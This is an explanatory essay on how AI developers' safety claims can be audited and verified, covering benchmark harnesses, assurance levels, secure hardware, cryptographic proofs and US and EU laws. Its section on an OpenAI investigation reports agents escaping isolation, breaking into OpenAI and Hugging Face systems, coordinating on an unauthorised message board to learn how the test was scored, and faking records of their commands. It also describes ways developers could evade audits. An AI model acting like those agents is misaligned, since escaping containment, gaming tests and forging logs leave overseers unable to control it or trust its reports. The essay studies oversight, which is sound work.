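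Disclosing redactions is easy, and it lets readers draw their own conclusions. Suppose developers with something embarrassing to hide heavily redact 60 per cent of their reports, and those with only ordinary trade secrets heavily redact 20 per cent. A hospital that initially thought the two kinds of developer equally likely should be 75 per cent confident that a heavily redacted report hides something embarrassing. One in four of the developers it suspects would be innocent. An evaluator can reduce this unfairness by describing what kind of information is missing and whether it changes the conclusion, as Apollo's terms allow.

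These measures do not establish whether the evaluator does good work. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose lists KPMG obtained, to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Some of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits but would also have to submit to the inspections.

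Inspectors also need to be checked, but the chain of checkers can be short because each layer needs to repeat only a small part of the work below it. In Gujarat, re-checking one reading in five was enough to improve the rest, and the colleges that did the re-checking had no clients among the plants. Repeating an evaluation of an AI model would be harder, because the inspector may need access to the same unreleased model and has no instrument that gives the right answer.

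An inspector could instead test the evaluator with faults the inspector already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, an inspector could arrange with a developer to hide 20 known faults in a model or its records. If the evaluator found ten and mentioned six of them in its public report, the inspector would estimate a 0.5 chance that the evaluator finds a fault and a 0.6 chance that it publishes one it has found. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and the developer's managers would have to keep the secret from evaluators working nearby.

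## Checking the claims of AI developers

Hiding 20 known faults in a model would test how well an evaluator finds faults, but developers also make other kinds of claims. A developer selling to the hospital might say that its model scored 94 per cent on a test, that a filter blocks requests for help with poisons, that the company will report any serious incident within three days, and that the risk of catastrophe is very low. An evaluator who repeats the test learns nothing about whether the company will report incidents.

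| Claim | How to check it | What the checker needs | How a listener can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result | Repeat the test | The same model, questions and settings | By assuming that the score would hold under other settings |
| A safeguard is in place | Inspect it and try to get round it | The working system and its logs | By assuming that nobody has changed it since |
| A promise about conduct | Watch what the company does over time | Complete records, and a promise definite enough to break | By trusting a promise that the company has never had to keep |
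| A judgement that risk is low | Examine the evidence and the reasoning | The evidence itself, including what the company has not published | By taking agreement with the conclusion as approval of the argument |

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues made an early case for checkable claims in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted developers to make claims specific enough to be proved false, and to supply evidence that others could evaluate. They proposed ten ways to make this easier, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of incidents, and secure chips.

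### A score and its conditions

A checker can confirm two very different scores for the same model, even though a test result should be the easiest claim to check. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

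The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

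| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort. Reasoning effort hardly affected its score in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a developer could more than triple its score by picking the effort setting after seeing the results.

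ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and the other harness a measure of what a model can do with its maker's tools. OpenAI gave only the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement's summary of Astra's results. Many people then compared it with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made this comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. A comparison that gives these advantages only to Astra therefore credits the new model with some of the improvement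 that came from the harness.

A hospital should ask the laboratory to repeat a test in the set-up that the hospital's staff will use. If they will run the model with its maker's memory features, a test that includes those features would be more informative. A test without them might be the better guide if the hospital's own software sends each patient's case to the model afresh. Neither of Astra's scores is strong evidence of how well it would handle patients' cases. ARC Prize itself points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

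### An investigation inside OpenAI

An inspector can check a safeguard by trying to defeat it or by studying what happened when it failed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

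Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

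OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this evidence might be incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor can check a developer's paperwork the same way, for example by picking incidents from an engineer's log and looking for them in the reports to management. This method gives less protection if the developer can edit both sets of records.

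The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had replaced the record of a command they ran with a fake one. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes to the message board, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. METR caught several errors, expected there were more, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let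 a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

The Decoder lists what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR could not run the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's repairs would succeed. OpenAI can truthfully say that outsiders investigated the incident, but the findings are not evidence that its agents are now properly contained.

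OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account. METR had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in public, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI removed some figures and part of one agent's name. After OpenAI's feedback, METR also made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers cannot see what the emphasis was before these changes. If a body that both sides trust held a dated copy of the first draft, somebody could compare it with the published version.

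### Promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke each commitment into specific points and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

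A score of zero for security means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because a detailed description would help thieves. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not confirm the promise than that companies broke it. An auditor inside the company could check its security measures without publishing the details.

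A record of kept promises is more convincing when there were more chances to break them. A company that has a 50% chance of reporting each serious incident has a one-in-eight chance of reporting three in a row, and about a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting ten. But a customer such as a hospital would need to know how many incidents occurred. If it sees only the incidents that the developer reports, every developer's record will look perfect. Someone checking a promise to report therefore needs access, through the company's internal logs or its employees, to incidents the company might prefer to keep quiet.

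### A judgement that the risk is low

Nobody can repeat a judgement the way they can repeat a test. For example, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that an AI system able to do research by itself could speed up the development of weapons or of more dangerous AI so much that nobody could respond in time.

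Anthropic argued that if a model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, it was not close to automating research in other important fields. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer show that it lacked this ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The table compares Anthropic's main claims with the verdicts in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

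| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Agrees, but finds significant problems with the reasoning |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain, because AI could greatly speed up research without doing all of it |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Agrees, but only with the help of outside evidence |
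| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Agrees |

The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so 15 people who each saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answers as 15 who saw none. Employees could also see from the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

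Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant problem in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. An outsider could not have found the mistake from the published sentence alone.

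METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had also relied on public use in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But Anthropic could not have had months of public use as evidence when it released the model in February. METR's agreement in May therefore makes the conclusion more credible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

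METR's objection about partial automation soon became more important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic's public statement could be true and still mislead anyone who took it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its pace.

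In November, METR published an 11-week study of the same question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was more definite than the evidence allowed. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the work.

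METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster too, and so increase the danger. He may well be right, but the public therefore has to take METR's word much as it had to take Anthropic's in August, although METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

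### How much an audit takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor has taken on the developer's word. The costs in the table are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor assumes | What could escape notice |
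|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, tested remotely with its safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs, records of computing use, and staff from several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs; problems outside the samples |
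| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and its training data, internal messages about safety, and any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring; collusion; hardware altered before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | The hardware checks and cryptography have no unknown flaws | Entirely new methods of evasion |

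An AAL-1 auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the developer had supplied a better-behaved model than the one it sells, the auditor might not notice. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare statistical signatures of the two models and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether it had reported only favorable results. At AAL-3, the auditor would also check how the developer had used its computing power. If records showed the use of only 80,000 of its 100,000 chips, the rest might have trained an undisclosed model. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a well-funded developer is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

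The lower levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. If 100 claims include eight mistakes and two lies, an AAL-1 audit that catches half of the mistakes and neither of the lies leaves six false claims among 96. Listeners are better off, because about 94 per cent of the remaining claims are true, up from 90 per cent. But lies now make up a third of the false claims instead of a fifth, and a developer that understands the method has little reason to expect it to catch a lie.

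An audit's findings can also be accurate for what the auditor examined but wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the developer's safest model and miss a riskier one that only its engineers use. The developer may relax a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a harmless chatbot gains control of other software. Or the public product may be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

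Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study whole companies and to state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that addressed part of this problem by assessing AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

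Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Developers have no established way to account for all their computing power, or to produce a trustworthy record of how they trained a model. AAL-3 would also need several accredited auditors, funding from a source other than the developer, and an oversight body to inspect the audit. For AAL-4, inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and governments would probably have to be involved. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

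Anthropic employees can share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This arrangement gives METR much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but less than AAL-3 requires, under which no system or decision would be off limits.

In a 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats third-party assessments as a supplement to a developer's own work, useful where an outsider can confirm a result, test a safeguard more rigorously or contribute expertise the company lacks. This approach is narrower than auditing a whole company, so it costs less and exposes fewer secrets. A biosecurity group, for example, can usefully assess a single model without access to board minutes. But if developers decide which of their claims need an outside opinion, a good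 result is weak evidence for the claims they did not submit.

### Proof without handing over the model

A laboratory that wants to repeat a test may not want to show the developer its questions, and the developer will not want to hand over its model. Attested hardware, meaning chips that can provide evidence of which software they are running, offers one way to run the test without revealing either.

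1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. Before the test, the chip loads the model and the testing software into a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, and computes a short fingerprint of them. Any change to either would almost certainly produce a different fingerprint.
3. The chip runs the test inside the enclave, where the machine's owner cannot watch or interfere. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the score and a random number that the laboratory has just sent, so that the developer cannot reuse an old statement.
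4. The laboratory checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against the one it expects.

Brundage and colleagues mention a pilot in which Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect both sides' secrets. The pilot involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The laboratory still has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000, then use the keys to sign false statements. A developer that keeps the servers in its own building has that access, so the laboratory would also need seals, cameras or inspectors, or would have to keep the servers itself.

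A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trustworthy chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits the developer to those weights without revealing them. When the laboratory sends questions, the developer returns the model's answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The laboratory can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike an enclave, this basic version does not hide the questions from the developer.

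Running a model takes billions of arithmetical steps, which the laboratory cannot repeat. Many proof systems let it check the calculation without repeating it, by encoding all the steps in polynomials, expressions such as 2x³ + x + 5. If the developer falsifies even one step, it gets the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree three or less can agree at no more than three values of x. If the laboratory picks x at random from 101 possible values, using arithmetic that wraps round at 101, it will detect a false polynomial at least 98 times in 101. Real systems choose from so many values that a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing. The developer also mixes random numbers into the proof, so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

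This is a random audit in which one check covers the whole calculation, but producing the proof takes a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, a single machine would need 104 days for a test with 10,000 questions, and the most capable models are probably far larger. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), by Tobin South and colleagues, showed how to combine proofs of separate answers into a proof of the overall score, but used much smaller models.

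Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model gave certain answers to certain questions. The developer might have trained the model on those questions, or run many tests and supplied a proof of only the best result. If a bad model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, and the tests are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20. The laboratory can prevent both by choosing the test and revealing fresh questions only after the developer has committed to a model. The hospital also needs proof that the model it later uses has the same fingerprint as the tested model and runs with the same settings.

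Proving that a test result is genuine doesn't show that the test is a good one. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test, so a cryptographic proof of their results would have been valid even though the cars polluted far more on the road. The hospital would learn more from an ordinary rerun of the model on last year's emergency cases than from a flawless proof of its score on exam questions.

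## Laws and agreements on auditing AI developers, and the claims of regulators

A hospital can ask an AI developer to run its model on last year's emergency cases, but unlike a government, it can't make the developer open its records or fine it for a false claim. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on the most capable AI models. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

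| Instrument | Claims covered | Who checks, and how often | What the public sees | Most that a false claim can cost the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, and whether the developer follows its own safety framework | No routine checker; the Attorney General can sue | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office can assess developers; the Attorney General can sue | Much the same, plus the office's annual report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
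| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same | An outside auditor hired by the developer, every year | Much the same, plus audit results | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever a developer submits for audit | A state-approved verifier or registered auditor, if the developer hires one | The state's criteria for verifiers | Nothing |
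| EU AI Act | Risks of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office or its experts, when they see a need | A summary of the training data; most other evidence stays with the Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | How signatories manage severe risks | Outside evaluators for each new model, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks | No separate fine, but the Act still applies |
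| White House Accord | Whether a company's internal controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator, at no set interval | Nothing required | Nothing |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on penalties, with little checking. The White House Accord and SB 813 encourage checking but impose no penalty on a developer that lies. SB 315 and the EU's AI Act use both checking and penalties, and the EU's fines are far larger.

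The state laws do not cover the claim that matters most to the hospital. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A model that puts one patient in a thousand in the wrong queue falls outside this definition. But the EU's Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and sets separate duties for them.

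### Penalties with little checking

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether it follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely but carelessly says its model is safe can still break the law. This gives developers a reason to look for their own honest mistakes, which they would not have if the law punished only deliberate lies.

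The word "misleading" extends SB 53's ban to some true statements. Anthropic's statement in August that its speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true but misleading. SB 53 might cover it, although a court would first have to decide whether the pace of research is a matter of catastrophic risk and whether the wording was reasonable.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies would find it safest to stop talking about catastrophic risk. The law limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. It doesn't require executives to discuss danger in interviews, so the objection may well hold there.

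SB 53 does not assign anyone to test what developers publish. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined an August 2025 draft that still contained rules for auditors, but the enacted law has none. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports or summaries under the state's public records law.

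Exposure therefore depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to look for protection elsewhere. This matters because OpenAI has dismissed three researchers, and what they had told outsiders is disputed.

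The law does preserve evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years. An investigator can compare the two versions during that time, but someone has to suspect a lie first.

The fine would not be a strong deterrent even if false claims were likely to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that a false safety claim is worth $100 million, or about two days' sales, to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. The next table gives the chance of being checked (v) needed to make honesty worthwhile, assuming the maximum fine is the only penalty.

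| Maximum fine | v needed if the check comes before release | v needed if it comes after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | 0.99 | Impossible |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.97 | Impossible |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | 0.91 | Impossible |
| $600 million (EU, 3% of turnover) | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After release, a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of exposure deters only lies worth less than $500,000 to the developer. Even fines for several violations would add up to a small total. If a court accepted the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI and counted each missing risk tier separately (four for each of two models), the maximum would be $8 million. Customers and investors could impose a much larger loss, and SB 53 may deter mainly by giving them an official finding to react to.

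DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very alike in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audit provisions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and publish annual reports. If that office hires people who can test models, New York could do considerably more checking than California without changing its law.

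### Audits without a penalty

In the one-page White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

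The auditors report to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish anything, so a hospital learns only that an audit should have taken place, though directors may learn a great deal from it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the agreement as morally binding. American consumer law might still apply to a company that publicly promised audits and never held them, since the Federal Trade Commission acted against TRUSTe for missing rechecks it had promised.

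California's SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" as auditors. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents its findings, has a conflict of interest or suffers a lapse in security. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but they have some reason to. If somebody later sues over harm caused by the model, a court may consider the audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive.

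An approved verifier may charge the developer market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The verifier could still be lenient to keep the client, as the auditors in Gujarat were. Its annual report to the state must cover its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings about any developer.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, also reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors. With a register, the hospital can check who may audit, and dishonest auditors risk losing their registration if the state is willing to remove them.

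### Audits backed by fines

Illinois was the first state to require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most capable models must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit if their revenue is above $500 million. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists further rules on the auditor's access, record keeping and publishing results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

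A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. A developer that promises ten thorough tests and runs nine may fail, while one that promises two easy tests and runs both can pass. An annual audit may also come after customers have moved on from the model under review, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. If G is $100 million and v is 0.5, honesty requires a total penalty of $200 million, but Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million per violation. With fines this small, an audit after release deters mainly through the embarrassment of a bad published result.

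The EU's AI Act allows large fines but sets no fixed timetable for checks. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or gives it misleading information. This power took effect in August 2026.

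After release, the EU's maximum fine would require v to be at least 0.17. Whether v is that high depends on how many models the AI Office examines and how well it examines them. A developer that has never seen the office open an evaluation may put the chance close to zero.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds more regular checks for developers that sign it. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses a severe risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI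 signed the Code, xAI signed the chapter that contains these terms, and Meta refused to sign.

### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is the easiest objection to measure. Brundage and colleagues put the starting cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company covered by the Illinois rule. The company also has to spend staff time on the audit, and AI auditors need computing power that accountants do not. Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* values the AI services used in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in at about $400,000. OpenAI provided them free. If it had charged for them, a nonprofit like METR might have had to read fewer transcripts.

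The same audit bill could ruin a small developer. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that audits too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. This is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold, but a weak one for exempting the largest companies. Developers that operate in several states and the EU could also pay for overlapping audits. To avoid this, SB 813 directs the agency to accept equivalent work done under other laws where practicable.

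A harder problem is finding enough auditors, because METR and the few groups like it are small. Supporters of a mandate can reply that guaranteed demand attracts people to the profession, and that Illinois has allowed until 2028. But demand alone also attracts the wrong people. Gujarat's mandate, for example, attracted auditors whose fees were too low to cover taking the measurements. A state that requires audits before it can judge auditors may have a similar problem. The Code of Practice at least allows for the shortage by excusing developers that cannot find a qualified auditor.

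An audit can also leave listeners worse off if they think it is stricter than it is. Suppose safe models pass 95 per cent of the time, and the hospital believes that unsafe ones pass 20 per cent of the time. If it starts from even odds, a pass raises its confidence that the model is safe to 83 per cent, so it buys. If unsafe models really pass 60 per cent of the time, its confidence should be only 61 per cent. With a gain of 1 from a safe model and a loss of 3 from an unsafe one, the hospital loses an average of 0.55 per purchase. Without the audit, it would not have bought the model.

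In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, perhaps ones the firm helped design, and customers read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants auditors to state their scope and exclusions, disclose their commercial ties and submit to independent review. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules that favour established firms, but her point about scope does not depend on that. Publishing how often an auditor fails the models it examines would also help, because a hospital that sees an auditor pass every model in three years has some reason to doubt the next pass.

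Finally, audits can expose secrets. An auditor with access to a model's weights or security plans is another person a thief can bribe or hack, and published findings can help competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's study. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises and taking no copies. Secure hardware would also let them run some tests on a model without having a copy of it. But someone trustworthy still has to see whatever the developer withholds from the public.

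Cost and secrecy seem manageable for a handful of very large companies. The shortage of competent auditors and the risk of false assurance are more serious, and they reinforce each other, because the shortage makes weak audits likely. Both are better reasons to set standards before a mandate begins than to have no mandate.

### Regulators as speakers

A hospital cannot check a government institute's claim that a model is safe any more than it can check the developer's. It might still prefer to rely on the institute, which has no model to sell, but the institute may have other reasons to misstate the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, belongs to a government department that has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to encourage the use of AI in public services. An institute could also exaggerate a danger to win a larger budget, or play one down because it failed to notice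 it earlier.

In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the Center, presented this as evidence of American dominance. The department also promotes American exports, which gives fair grounds for scepticism. The finding may still be right, and because DeepSeek had published its models' weights, a university in any country could rerun the public tests and report any difference. Outsiders could not check an institute's verdict on an unreleased American model in this way.

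To check an institute's work, outsiders first need to know its methods. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they finished it by the 1 August deadline. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House would discuss the framework with companies but not publish it. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to release the framework in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

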